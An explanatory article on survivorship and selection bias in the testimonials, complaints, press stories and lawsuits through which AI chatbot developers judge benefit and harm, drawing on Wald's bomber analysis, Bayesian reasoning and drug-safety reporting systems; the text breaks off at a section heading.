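# Testimonials and survivorship bias in how AI developers judge real-world benefit and harm

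## How users' stories reach an AI developer, and who is missing from them

Companies that build AI chatbots learn how the chatbots affect people largely from the users themselves. Users send thanks, rate answers, complain, sue, fill in surveys and talk to reporters. Companies also keep records of conversations, and researchers sometimes run trials. Each of these sources leaves out some users, and whether a user appears often depends on how things turned out for them. This makes it hard to tell from the evidence how much good or harm a product does.

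Two users might each talk to a chatbot through a suicidal crisis. One recovers and writes to the company some weeks later that the chatbot saved their life. The other dies. The survivor's letter is sincere and may well be right, but the company will hear about the other user only if a parent, partner or friend finds the conversations and gets in touch. The survivor's letter is a first-hand report, meaning an account by the person affected. It is also a testimonial, which is a user's own unsolicited account of being helped by a product. A parent's account of the user who died would be a second-hand report. Both accounts are self-selected reports, meaning that they exist because someone chose to send them.

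Selection bias is error that arises when the cases someone observes differ systematically from the cases they want to know about. A company that reads its mail to learn how its chatbot affects people in crisis observes only those who wrote, not everyone in crisis who used it. Survivorship bias is the form of selection bias in which those who failed, died or left are missing from the observed cases. Users who left matter as much as those who died, because someone who felt worse after trying a chatbot and deleted the account could write to the company but usually won't. Collecting more letters from survivors doesn't correct the bias, because the same people are still missing.

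### The pictures on Samothrace

Cicero told a story about this in the first century BC. Diagoras of Melos, a Greek poet reputed to be an atheist, is on Samothrace, an island whose gods sailors credited with rescues at sea. People who had vowed offerings during a storm and survived put up painted pictures there. A friend asks Diagoras whether all these pictures don't prove that the gods care about human beings. In the translation reprinted in Emory University's *Literary Texts*, Diagoras answers that "there are nowhere any pictures of those who have been shipwrecked and drowned".

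The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius attributes a similar retort to another philosopher, Diogenes, who says there would be far more offerings if the people who were not saved had made them too. This version is bolder than Cicero's because it implies that a great many people drowned, which nobody could learn from the pictures. Cicero's Diagoras says only that the pictures would look the same whether or not vows worked.

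To find out whether vows worked, a visitor would have needed to know how many sailors lived and how many drowned, both among those who vowed and among those who didn't. The pictures show only some of those who vowed and lived. People can be divided into four groups in the same way, by whether they used a chatbot and whether they survived. Testimonials come from users who survived, and lawsuits over deaths concern users who died. People who never used the chatbot appear in neither, although any claim that it made a difference depends on a comparison with them.

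### Wald's bombers

The standard modern example of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, American officers want to put armour on bombers where returning planes have the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald tells them to armour the engines, which have few holes, because planes hit in the engines did not come back. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* compares this story with the surviving documents and finds very little evidence for its best parts. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and do not describe a meeting with the generals. However, Casselman's postscript gives the story some support by quoting W. Allen Wallis, whose memoir is the main source on Wald's wartime research group. Wallis wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes.

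What the memoranda do contain is a method for reasoning about planes that nobody could inspect. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of the wartime work, takes an invented mission of 400 bombers, of which 359 return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Suppose that enemy fire caused every loss and that a plane survives any single hit with the same probability *q*. The 68 planes that came home with one hit then stand for 68/*q* planes that would have taken exactly one hit had the bullets been harmless. The 29 with two hits stand for 29/*q*², and so on. Together these must account for all the planes that did not come home untouched, which is 400 minus 240:

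$$\frac{68}{q}+\frac{29}{q^2}+\frac{12}{q^3}+\frac{10}{q^4}=160$$

The solution is about 0.85. Engines make up 27 per cent of the plane's exposed area but have only 19 per cent of the hits on returning planes. From this shortfall, Wald infers that a plane has only a 0.61 probability of surviving an engine hit, against 0.95 for a fuselage hit. The popular story therefore has the statistics right. Its claim about armour also has some support, since the last memorandum says that conclusions of this kind can serve as "guides for locating protective armor".

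The popular story leaves out two things Wald had to know besides where the holes were. He needed the number of planes sent out and where bullets would land if they did no damage. He proposed to get the second from the spread of the enemy's guns or by firing dummy bullets at a plane. Without knowing where bullets would land, the problem has no solution, as Wald shows with a simple case. Suppose every hole on the returning planes is in one area. Either the enemy never hits the rest of the plane or every hit there is fatal, and the surviving planes look the same in both cases.

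A developer that gets few complaints from severely distressed users is in the same position. Few of them may have been harmed, or those who were may have been unable to complain. The developer can't tell which by reading the complaints more carefully. Like Wald, it needs information from another source.

### The channels

News of a chatbot's effects reaches its developer by at least nine routes.

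| Channel | Who can appear | Who cannot, or seldom does |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to executives | Living users with a story and the wish to tell it | The dead, people who quit without a word, people who noticed no effect |
| Ratings of answers | Users who judge a reply on the spot | Users whose advice turned out badly a week later |
| Repeat use | Everyone who comes back, whether helped or merely hooked | Everyone who left, whether cured, bored or harmed |
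| Complaints | Users and relatives who blame the product and find out where to write | People who never connect their trouble with the product |
| Press reports | People whose story is striking enough for a reporter | People with ordinary outcomes, good or bad |
| Lawsuits | People with a grave injury, some evidence and a lawyer, or their families | People with small or unprovable harms, and everyone the product helped |
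| Log analysis | Users whose conversations the developer keeps and studies | Non-users, and users whose conversations it does not keep |
| Surveys | People whom the surveyor can reach and who agree to answer | The dead, the very ill, and former users if the list holds only current ones |
| Trials | Volunteers who meet the entry conditions and stay to the end | People the researchers turn away as too high a risk, and dropouts |

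These channels are biased in different directions. Letters and repeat use tend to make a product look better than it is. Press reports and lawsuits tend to make it look worse, because routine successes, such as a useful recipe or cover letter, rarely make the news and don't lead to lawsuits. An executive who reads only thank-you letters, or a member of the public who reads only court filings, will therefore misjudge the chatbot even if everything they read is true. Combining the two sources doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how large either error is and so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

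Wald could not examine the planes that were shot down, whereas a developer's chat logs may include every message that a user sent before dying. But when an account goes quiet, the logs don't show whether the user recovered, switched to a rival product, lost interest or died.

### Reporting rate, denominator, counterfactual and net impact

Four quantities separate a pile of stories from a finding about benefit or harm.

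The reporting rate is the share of people with a given outcome who report it. If a chatbot helps 200 people stop smoking and 10 of them write to say so, the reporting rate is 5 per cent. The developer hears from those 10 and has no direct way of learning about the other 190. The rate also varies with the outcome. It is zero for first-hand reports of death, and shame, illness or indifference can lower it for many other outcomes. Users also seldom report small benefits, such as getting slightly better at spreadsheets.

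A count of reports gives no rate without a denominator, which is the number of people exposed to the product. Fifty reports of panic attacks after the launch of a voice feature would be alarming if 1,000 people had tried it, because the rate would be one in 20. If ten million people had tried it, the rate would be one in 200,000. A rate that low would mostly reflect how few people report panic attacks to a software company, because many more than fifty people in any ten million have one in an ordinary month.

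The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person without the product. A woman with chest pain asks a chatbot what to do, it tells her to go to hospital, and doctors there treat her for a heart attack. If she would otherwise have phoned her brother, a nurse, and heard the same advice, the chatbot changed little. If she would otherwise have gone to bed, it may have saved her life. Her letter of thanks could be the same in both cases, because she does not know what she would otherwise have done.

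Counterfactuals matter just as much for harm, as Cicero's second anecdote about Diagoras illustrates. In the passage, reprinted by Emory University, Diagoras is on a ship in a storm, and the others aboard say they brought it on themselves by giving passage to an atheist. He points to other ships struggling on the same course and asks whether each of them also has a Diagoras on board. For a chatbot, the other ships are similar people who did not use one. When a user dies after months of conversation, part of the question is how many of those similar people died over the same months. The answer does not by itself clear the product, which may still have contributed to the death, but it does give the baseline that deaths among users have to exceed to support a claim of harm.

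Net impact is total benefit minus total harm across everyone affected, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose 100 pupils use a tutoring chatbot, and 90 score 2 marks higher than they would have without it while 10 score 20 marks lower. The gains total 180 marks and the losses 200, so the net impact is a loss of 20 marks, even though nine in ten pupils could truthfully say the chatbot helped. If the ten had lost only 10 marks each, the net impact would have been a gain of 80 marks, and the nine in ten could still have said the same. Marks can be added up, but weighing a death against a million saved hours also requires a moral judgement. "Everyone affected" includes people who never used the product, such as a husband whose wife now confides in a chatbot instead of him.

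### Why scale matters

ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly active users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, a company post about its advertising business. With that many users, even rare outcomes affect many people. Suppose that in a given week the chatbot greatly helps one user in a million and greatly harms another. Each group would have about 1,000 people. If one in ten of them wrote to the company, or had a family member who did, it would receive about 100 stories of each kind that week, or more than 5,000 of each over a year at that rate. Either set could fill an inbox or a newspaper series and persuade its readers, but they would learn little from it about the other 999,998 users in each million.

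At this scale, coincidence also produces stories. In any population of a billion people, thousands die on an ordinary day. Nearly all of the weekly users among them will have talked to the chatbot in their last days, some about what killed them. Far more people get over a depression, leave a bad marriage or receive a correct diagnosis in the same week, many of them while using a chatbot. Even a product with no effect on anyone would produce many true accounts in which someone used it and then something momentous happened.

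The number of users also changes quickly, which makes trends in the number of stories hard to interpret. CTV News reported that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly active users in late February 2026. By the end of September it had 1.2 billion, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a Russian news report of OpenAI's announcement. The number of users grew by a third in seven months, so letters and complaints could both have risen by a third while the product's effect on each user stayed the same.

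Even an exact count of weekly users is the wrong denominator for many questions. Some harms build up over months of daily conversation and can affect only people who use the chatbot that much, just as only someone in danger of suicide can be rescued from it. For questions like these, the developer needs to know how many of its users are in the relevant group, which it can't learn from the total.

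## What a self-selected report can and cannot prove

Suppose a developer goes through a year's mail and finds twice as many thank-you letters as complaints. Whether the product helped more people than it harmed depends on something the mail does not reveal, namely how much likelier the helped were to write than the harmed. The number of letters is the number of people helped times the share of them who write. The number of complaints is the number of people harmed times the share of them who complain. Dividing one by the other gives

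$$\frac{\text{letters}}{\text{complaints}}=\frac{\text{people helped}}{\text{people harmed}}\times\frac{\text{reporting rate of the helped}}{\text{reporting rate of the harmed}}$$

Suppose a product has helped 1,000 people and harmed 5,000. If 5 per cent of those helped write to praise it and 0.5 per cent of those harmed complain, the developer receives 50 letters of praise and 25 complaints. The product harmed five people for every one it helped, but praise outnumbers complaints 2:1 because the people it helped were ten times as likely to write. If both rates were ten times as high, the developer would receive 500 letters of praise and 250 complaints, and the ratio would be just as misleading.

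The developer can't infer from the mail how many people the product helped or harmed, either. The same 50 letters and 25 complaints would arrive if the product had helped 5,000 people, of whom 1 per cent wrote, and harmed 1,000, of whom 2.5 per cent complained. But when letters outnumber complaints two to one, the harmed can outnumber the helped only if the helped are more than twice as likely to write. A developer with good evidence that the difference is smaller than that would have a good argument that the product helped more people than it harmed.

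Reporting rates can differ by much more than a factor of two. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) compared Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with a clinical trial that gave participants the same book. After about six months, 64 of 69 reviewers reported losing 10 kg or more, compared with 19 of 71 people in the trial. If the two groups were otherwise alike and the reviewers told the truth, the formula implies that people who lost that much were about 35 times as likely to post a review with their results as people who didn't. The true factor may well be smaller, since the reviewers could have started heavier or followed the diet more closely. Fake reviews probably don't explain the gap, because they should cluster around new editions, and the gap stayed about the same size from 1996 to 2012.

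This kind of bias can inflate some products' reputations more than others, so a worse product can look better. De Barra and colleagues prove that for any treatment, there is a possible treatment with strictly worse outcomes that earns a better average report, given a suitable tendency for better outcomes to be reported more often. Suppose two chatbots each talk to 100 people in distress. With either one, 50 people get much better. The other 50 stay the same with the first chatbot and get worse with the second. If people who got worse never write, the first chatbot gets both delighted and indifferent letters, while the second gets only delighted ones. If these were two versions of a model, a developer who chose between them by the tone of the letters would pick the worse one.

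Press attention can instead make harms more likely to be reported than benefits. Suppose a product helps 5,000 people and harms 1,000, and reporters write up 5 per cent of the harms and 0.5 per cent of the benefits. Readers see 50 stories of harm and 25 of benefit, although the product helped five times as many people as it harmed.

Real coverage has further distortions. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for psychiatric crises that journalists had linked to chatbots, and found 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with complete information on severity, 35 concerned a suicide. As Chung and colleagues point out, these are proportions of press reports and have no denominator. Newspapers are far more likely to report a death than a month of bad sleep, so the share of articles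 about suicide doesn't measure the share of harms that are suicides. There were also about two articles per case on average, so a reader who counts headlines will count many people twice.

### What a product with no effect would receive

The formula sorts people into the helped and the harmed, but the people who write are those who believe the product helped or harmed them. Suppose a million people in crisis talk to a chatbot that makes no difference to any of them, and 900,000 recover. If one in 10,000 of those who recover credits the chatbot and writes to say so, 90 letters arrive, each accurately describing a crisis, a conversation and a recovery. The other 100,000 do not recover. If one in 1,000 of them has a relative who blames the chatbot and complains, 100 complaints arrive. An investigator could confirm every date and message in all 190 accounts and still not discover that the chatbot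 had no effect.

Something similar seems to happen with fertility pills. De Barra and colleagues also collected 552 reviews of herbal and vitamin pills for women trying to conceive. They found no strong evidence that the pills work and assumed that the effect was small, yet 186 reviewers reported a pregnancy. Among reviewers who had taken the pills for about one menstrual cycle, 100 of 190 (53%) were pregnant, compared with 129 of 340 women (38%) in the first cycle of a German study. The German women had learned to time intercourse to their fertile days, and the study had excluded couples with fertility problems. Reviewers who said how long they had been trying had typically been trying for a year already. It is hard to explain their higher pregnancy rate unless women who conceived were more likely to write reviews.

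People readily credit an improvement to whatever came before it. *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions*, a survey study that used scenarios about various illnesses, found that people favoured continuing a treatment after some improvement, even though the treatment might not have caused it. In *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment Facilitates the Development*, Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014) gave participants an imaginary medicine that did nothing, and those who used it more often were more likely to believe it worked. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening will have talked to it shortly before any recovery or relapse.

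A product's effect also depends on what it replaced. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that the choice of counterfactual can change whether an effect is beneficial or harmful, as well as its size. For example, an evening with a chatbot may help a lonely man compared with an evening alone, but harm him compared with an evening with friends.

### How far one letter should move belief

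Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's belief. Let "benefit" be the hypothesis that a product's net impact is good and "harm" the hypothesis that it is bad. When a letter of thanks arrives,

$$\frac{P(\text{benefit}\mid\text{letter})}{P(\text{harm}\mid\text{letter})}=\frac{P(\text{benefit})}{P(\text{harm})}\times\frac{P(\text{letter}\mid\text{benefit})}{P(\text{letter}\mid\text{harm})}$$

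The left side is the odds after the letter, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the letter was under each hypothesis.

In the earlier example, a harmful product helped 1,000 people and harmed 5,000, while a beneficial one helped 5,000 and harmed 1,000, with each case of help or harm mattering equally. If 5 per cent of those who were helped write a letter, the harmful product brings in about 50 letters and the beneficial one about 250. At least one letter is practically certain in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, and receiving a letter should change a developer's confidence in the product's benefit by almost nothing. Even if the chance of receiving a letter were 99 per cent for the beneficial product and 95 per cent for the harmful one, a developer who began with 50 per cent confidence should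 end at about 51 per cent.

The number of letters would be more informative, but only to someone who knew what share of the people helped write in. Fifty letters suggest that the product is the harmful one if 5 per cent write, and the beneficial one if 1 per cent do.

Suppose the developer instead picks one of the 6,000 affected users at random and establishes that the product helped her. The chance of that result was five in six for the beneficial product and one in six for the harmful one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5, which should raise the developer's confidence in benefit from 50 to 83 per cent. Her account is stronger evidence than an identically worded letter from another user because the developer would have heard from her whatever had happened to her.

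*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses a coin example to show that the same true report can support opposite conclusions, depending on the rule the speaker used to decide what to report. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had planned to report those three flips however they landed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and the odds become 8:1. If the speaker's rule was to report every head and no tails, the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails. Each tail halves the odds, so they fall to 1:16.

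A developer reading letters of thanks knows less than this listener. It may not know how many people used the product in a crisis, which corresponds to the number of flips, and most of the people the product helped never write, so most heads go unreported. If the speaker mentioned only one head in twenty, each unmentioned flip would multiply the odds by about 0.98 instead of by a half. Over thousands of flips these factors combine into strong evidence, but the developer would need the reporting rate and the number of flips to calculate it.

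Evidence often passes through more than one filter. A user decides to write, and then an executive decides which letter to read out at a conference. When a family decides to sue, its lawyer chooses which messages to quote. Yudkowsky notes that courts rely on two opposed sides to bring out all the evidence between them, but that works less well here because neither the company nor the people suing it have much reason to mention the many users who were barely affected.

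A filtered report still has some value as evidence. Yudkowsky also warns against using a filter as an excuse to ignore any evidence one dislikes. A company that dismisses lawsuits as hand-picked tragedies while quoting its own fan mail makes this mistake, and so does a critic who does the reverse.

Many people don't correct for filters at all. In the experiments in Enke's *What You See Is All There Is*, a substantial fraction of participants took the average of the information they saw as the average of the whole. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game where players could learn from other people's outcomes. Similarly, when de Barra and colleagues asked people online to choose between two diets, most preferred the one with ordinary Amazon reviews to the one whose reviews the researchers had selected and edited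 to match trial results. More positive reviews were enough to produce this preference, while exaggerated weight loss on its own made no difference.

### Can it, did it, and how often

A report that is weak evidence about net impact may still be good evidence for a narrower claim. Different evidence is needed to show that a chatbot can talk someone out of suicide, that it did so in one case and that it often does so. The same is true of the three corresponding claims about a chatbot driving someone to suicide.

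Investigators of vaccine injuries call the first two questions "Can it?" and "Did it?" (World Health Organization, *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)*, 2019). Lawyers call them general causation and specific causation (Green, Freedman and Gordis, *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, 2011).

Reports are most useful for "Can it?", because they alert people to possibilities that nobody had thought to study. WHO gives the example of RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The trials before its approval in 1998 found no statistically significant serious side effects. Reports then emerged of vaccinated infants developing a bowel obstruction, and at first nobody could tell whether the vaccine was responsible. The reports led investigators to compare risks, and they found a higher risk among vaccinated infants. In October 1999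 the American advisory committee withdrew its recommendation. Reports can bring benefits to light in the same way, since WHO's definition of a safety signal includes good effects as well as bad ones. Several letters from people who say a chatbot got them to see a doctor would be a reason to study whether it does.

Even with a full record of what happened, it is hard to tell whether a product caused a particular person's harm. WHO advises that a single report can seldom establish that a vaccine caused an event. Investigators have to consider everything else that could explain it, such as an earlier illness, a new one or another drug, and often they can conclude only that the evidence is consistent with the vaccine as a cause. The evidence is stronger when the event recurs after each exposure. One patient developed the same rare nerve disorder three times, each within weeks of a tetanus vaccination.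 Similarly, if a chatbot user's delusions faded whenever he stopped using it and returned whenever he started again, that would be stronger evidence than a single episode. It would still be weaker than the tetanus case, because the returning delusions may be what led him back to the chatbot.

Chat logs can prove what the chatbot wrote. If a log shows a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, the developer has proof of a dangerous reply and can fix the fault without first establishing whether the reply caused a death. A log of a chatbot calmly directing someone to a crisis line likewise proves that it can respond well.

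Reports alone cannot show how often something happens. At best they give a minimum number of cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 self-selected accounts of harm. Even if investigators confirmed every one, they would not know whether the total was a few hundred people or a few million. The minimum can matter a great deal when even one case is intolerable, but net impact depends on the totals for both benefit and harm.

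### When an anecdote is enough

Medicine does accept some conclusions on the strength of anecdotes. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of drug injury that a well-documented case can establish without a further study:

- The injury contains the drug itself, as when a urinary stone consists mostly of triamterene, a drug that some patients take.
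- The place or pattern of the injury gives the cause away, as with ulcers where someone has put aspirin directly on the lining of the mouth.
- A test on the patient reproduces the reaction, as when skin reacts to the drug and light together but not to either alone.
- The patient has an infection with the same organism that was in the product.

In all of these cases, the evidence ties the drug to the injury in that patient, so nobody needs to compare the patient with others. Aronson and Hauben exclude cases where the link is less certain, such as a stone with only a little triamterene in it, because the drug may have settled on a stone that was forming anyway. They add that measuring the size of the risk still takes separate data.

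A benefit can also be obvious because it follows treatment so quickly. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) describes a child with a bead stuck high in one nostril. At a nurse's suggestion, the mother covered the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came loose. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, or 720 periods of ten seconds, and came out within ten seconds of the treatment, the rate of removal during treatment was about 1,440 times the rate before. This figure counts half a removal before treatment to avoid dividing by zero. With a difference this large, no trial is needed to show that the blowing worked.

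Glasziou and colleagues suggest trusting such a comparison when the rate ratio is above 10 and the probability of so large a difference by chance is below 1 per cent. Hidden differences between treated and untreated people can easily double a rate, but they rarely multiply it by ten. Hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene each had an apparent effect of only about twofold, and both misled doctors before trials corrected them. The condition's usual course also matters, because a sudden change stands out in a stable condition such as a stuck bead. Glasziou and colleagues list depression among the fluctuating conditions, in which individual cases are liable to mislead.

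### Testing "it saved my life"

A letter from someone who survived a suicidal crisis meets neither standard. The chatbot leaves a record of its words, but a recovery contains nothing comparable to the drug in the stone. Timing doesn't help much either. Suppose a woman's crises usually lift after about six hours, and one night she opens a chatbot and feels safe within an hour. The rate ratio is about 6, which is short of 10. She is also more likely to write about that night than about one when she talked to the chatbot until dawn and felt no better. And people tend to seek help when they feel worst, after which most will feel somewhat better whatever they do.

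Even a very large effect on deaths would hardly show in the letters. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot during crises in which 100 of them would otherwise die, and it prevents 95 of those deaths. That cuts deaths from 100 to 5, a twentyfold reduction and well above the threshold. Any of the 9,995 survivors might sincerely write that the chatbot saved their life, although it saved only 95 of them. If it had prevented no deaths, 9,900 survivors could write the same letter. The number of possible letter-writers therefore differs by less than 1 per cent between a chatbot that prevents nearly every death and one that prevents none.

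A father's account of his son's suicide has the same difficulty. The log may show that the chatbot said terrible things, and that may be grounds for blaming the company. But it does not show what the son would have done without the chatbot, and suicide, like depression, has many possible causes. The account is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove causation the way the stone does. In some cases, the log and the history together may make it very likely that the chatbot played a causal role.

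Some accounts about chatbots could meet the standard. Suppose a toddler is choking on a grape, her parents have tried everything they know, and a chatbot describes a manoeuvre they had never heard of. They try it and the grape flies out. As with the bead in the nostril, the problem was not going to resolve by itself and the result came within seconds. For harm, suppose a man is about to throw away a mushroom when a chatbot assures him that it is edible. He eats it and falls ill, and the hospital finds death cap toxin in his body. Together, the chat log and the toxin test show that he was poisoned because he followed the chatbot's advice.

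Accounts like these would show that a chatbot can save or endanger a life and that it did so once. Finding out how often this happens would still require a count that included the other outcomes. For the bead in the nostril, Glasziou and colleagues found one case series, in which the mother's technique worked for 15 of 19 children.

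## What medicine and product safety learned from self-selected reports

Drug regulators have collected self-selected reports of harm for more than sixty years, a practice they call spontaneous reporting. A doctor, patient or relative who suspects that a medicine has hurt someone sends in a report, and specialists search the reports for safety signals, which are patterns that justify an investigation but do not establish cause or frequency. Complaints about chatbots are the same kind of evidence, and drug regulators have had time to measure its flaws.

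### From thalidomide to national databases

Thalidomide went on sale in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness, which it relieved effectively. As Vargesson (2015) recounts in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961. Mothers who took it gave birth to more than 10,000 children with severe malformations. A woman who thanked the manufacturer for ending her nausea could have been right about that benefit without knowing that the drug could harm her child.

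Two doctors made the connection independently, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia. According to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*, McBride's letter to *The Lancet* compared a usual malformation rate of 1.5 per cent with a rate of up to 20 per cent among babies whose mothers had taken the drug. As an obstetrician, McBride also saw the healthy babies, so he had a denominator, though a small one. *The clinical case report* points out that his letter came too late to prompt the drug's withdrawal, which the company had announced two weeks earlier.

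Nobody knows how many women took thalidomide or how many pregnancies it damaged. Many affected babies probably died before birth, and up to 40 per cent of those born with severe damage died in infancy. Doctors based their diagnostic criteria on the worst-affected children they could examine. The drug causes damage only between about the 20th and 36th days after fertilisation, so a woman who took it later could honestly report a healthy baby.

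Thalidomide's harm was comparatively easy to detect because the malformations it caused rarely occur together for any other reason. Suppose a drug raises its users' yearly risk of a heart attack from 10 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000. A doctor with 100 such patients would expect one heart attack a year without the drug and one or two with it, and would have no reason to suspect the drug in any particular case.

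Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, in response to thalidomide. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the scheme, which handles about 60,000 reports in an average year, according to *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated* by Alison Cave, the agency's chief safety officer. Patients have been able to report since 2005. MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme* says people need only a suspicion, not proof. The agency wants every suspected reaction reported for new medicines under extra monitoring, but chiefly the serious ones for established medicines, so a mild rash may be counted for a new drug and not for an old one.

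For years, doctors, patients and manufacturers in the United States sent reports about drugs to a database called FAERS and reports about vaccines to another called VAERS. In March 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched a single platform, AEMS, to replace FAERS and display the VAERS data. The agency's staff had been processing about 6 million reports a year across seven databases.

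The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). According to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, a report gives the type of vaccine, the date of the injection, when the problem began, and the person's other illnesses, medicines and medical history. The law requires health workers and manufacturers to report certain events, but anyone may report any event. Staff accept reports without judging whether the vaccine was responsible.

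FDA warns that nobody has verified the information in these reports, that many are duplicates, that the product may not have caused the event, and that the reports cannot show how often an event occurs. The guide to interpreting VAERS data gives an example of coincidence. American infants get most of their vaccines between two and six months of age, when they are also at greatest risk of seizures and sudden infant death, so some of these events would occur soon after an injection even if vaccines were harmless. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* notes that the public database does not give the normal rate of such events for comparison.

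Self-selected reports can still alert regulators to possible harms. Cave describes a small number of Yellow Cards about patients who developed calciphylaxis, a rare disease that causes wounds that don't heal, while taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The reports led the agency to search further, and it then added a warning to the product information.

### How many reports never arrive

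Researchers estimate how much these systems miss by looking intensively for drug reactions in a clinic or hospital and then checking how many were reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 per cent. Even in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85 per cent.

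The spread in under-reporting rates matters more than the median. A hundred genuine reports would represent about 560 reactions if 82 per cent go unreported, but 5,000 if 98 per cent do. Reporting rates vary widely even for similar emergencies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4 per cent of them reached the national programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6 per cent of 81 severe skin reactions.

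The estimate that 94 per cent of adverse reactions to medicines go unreported comes from settings where trained staff have a form and an address to send it to, so it gives no basis for multiplying complaints about a chatbot by 17. Doing so would also assume that the chatbot caused the harm in every complaint.

### Publicity and launches

In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted reports of side effects from the new version. Before any news coverage, the national centre that collects these reports received an average of 6 a month. It received 79 a month during four months in which the country's most-watched news programme ran four items about patients' complaints. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the programme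 had mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24, and reports of dizziness, which it had not mentioned, rose from 0.2 to 7.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect feel it or blame the medicine for symptoms they would have had anyway. The government agencies maintained that the two versions were pharmaceutically identical, which supports this reading. But the counts could be similar if some patients had had real trouble with the new brand for months and learned from the news where to report it. Complaints also contributed to the news coverage, since the second item announced that more than 200 people had already reported reactions.

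Official warnings seem to have less influence on reporting than television. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) compared reports on 43 drugs before and after an FDA alert with reports on the same drugs before and after a sham alert date 15 months earlier. Reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones, and rose by at least half after seven of each. Most of the authors worked for a company that analyses such reports. The sham dates are also a weak control, because the FDA may issue an alert when reports have been climbing, and the climb would then fall in the period after the sham date. Reports of the specific side effects named in the alerts are consistent with this. From the year before to the year after, their median count rose by 59 per cent around the sham dates and fell by 5 per cent around the real ones.

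There are exceptions. *Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists* found a jump in reports of hair loss from the weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide around the time the FDA flagged the problem in 2023. The paper could not rule out media attention as the reason.

Reporting also changes as a product ages. In 1984 the British researcher J. C. P. Weber found that reports on a group of painkillers peaked at the end of the second year and then fell. Many later writers treated this "Weber effect" as a general law. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) looked for it in 334,984 reports on 62 drugs and mostly failed to find it. Reports typically rose for about three quarters after approval and then stayed level. More recently, *Diverging Safety Signals* found the pattern for one of three drugs for a muscle-wasting disease.

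Weber himself had observed that reports of mild reactions declined while reports of serious ones stayed steady. Hoffman and colleagues had no figures for how many people took each drug, so if sales were growing, the reporting rate could have been falling even though the number of reports stayed level.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators have a way to get some information from reports without knowing how many people took a drug. They ask whether a given problem makes up an unusually large share of the drug's reports. Let *a* be the number of reports that link the drug to the problem and *b* the number that link it to anything else. Let *c* and *d* be the same two counts for all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is

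$$\text{PRR}=\frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Suppose a database holds 200 reports about a new drug, 30 of which mention liver injury, and 400 reports about all other drugs, 20 of which do. The shares are 15 and 5 per cent, a ratio of 3. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* counts a result as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how poorly chance explains the difference) is at least 4, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio is entirely above 1. Here the statistic is about 17 and the interval runs from about 1.7 to 5.1, so liver injury counts as a signal.

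The ratio is attractive because uniform under-reporting cancels out. If only one in twenty problems of every kind gets reported, both shares are the same as they would be with full reporting. However, the ratio also depends on the number of reports of other problems. Suppose a television programme about rashes brings in another 200 reports on the new drug. Liver injury then accounts for 30 of 400 reports, or 7.5 per cent, so the ratio drops to 1.5 and the signal disappears, even though patients' livers are no healthier. A programme about liver injury would have raised the ratio, also without any change in patients' health.

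A ratio of 3 also does not mean triple the risk. *Adverse event signals associated with targeted therapy plus chemotherapy in colorectal cancer* states that its calculations on FDA data cannot estimate absolute or relative risk.

### Judging a single case

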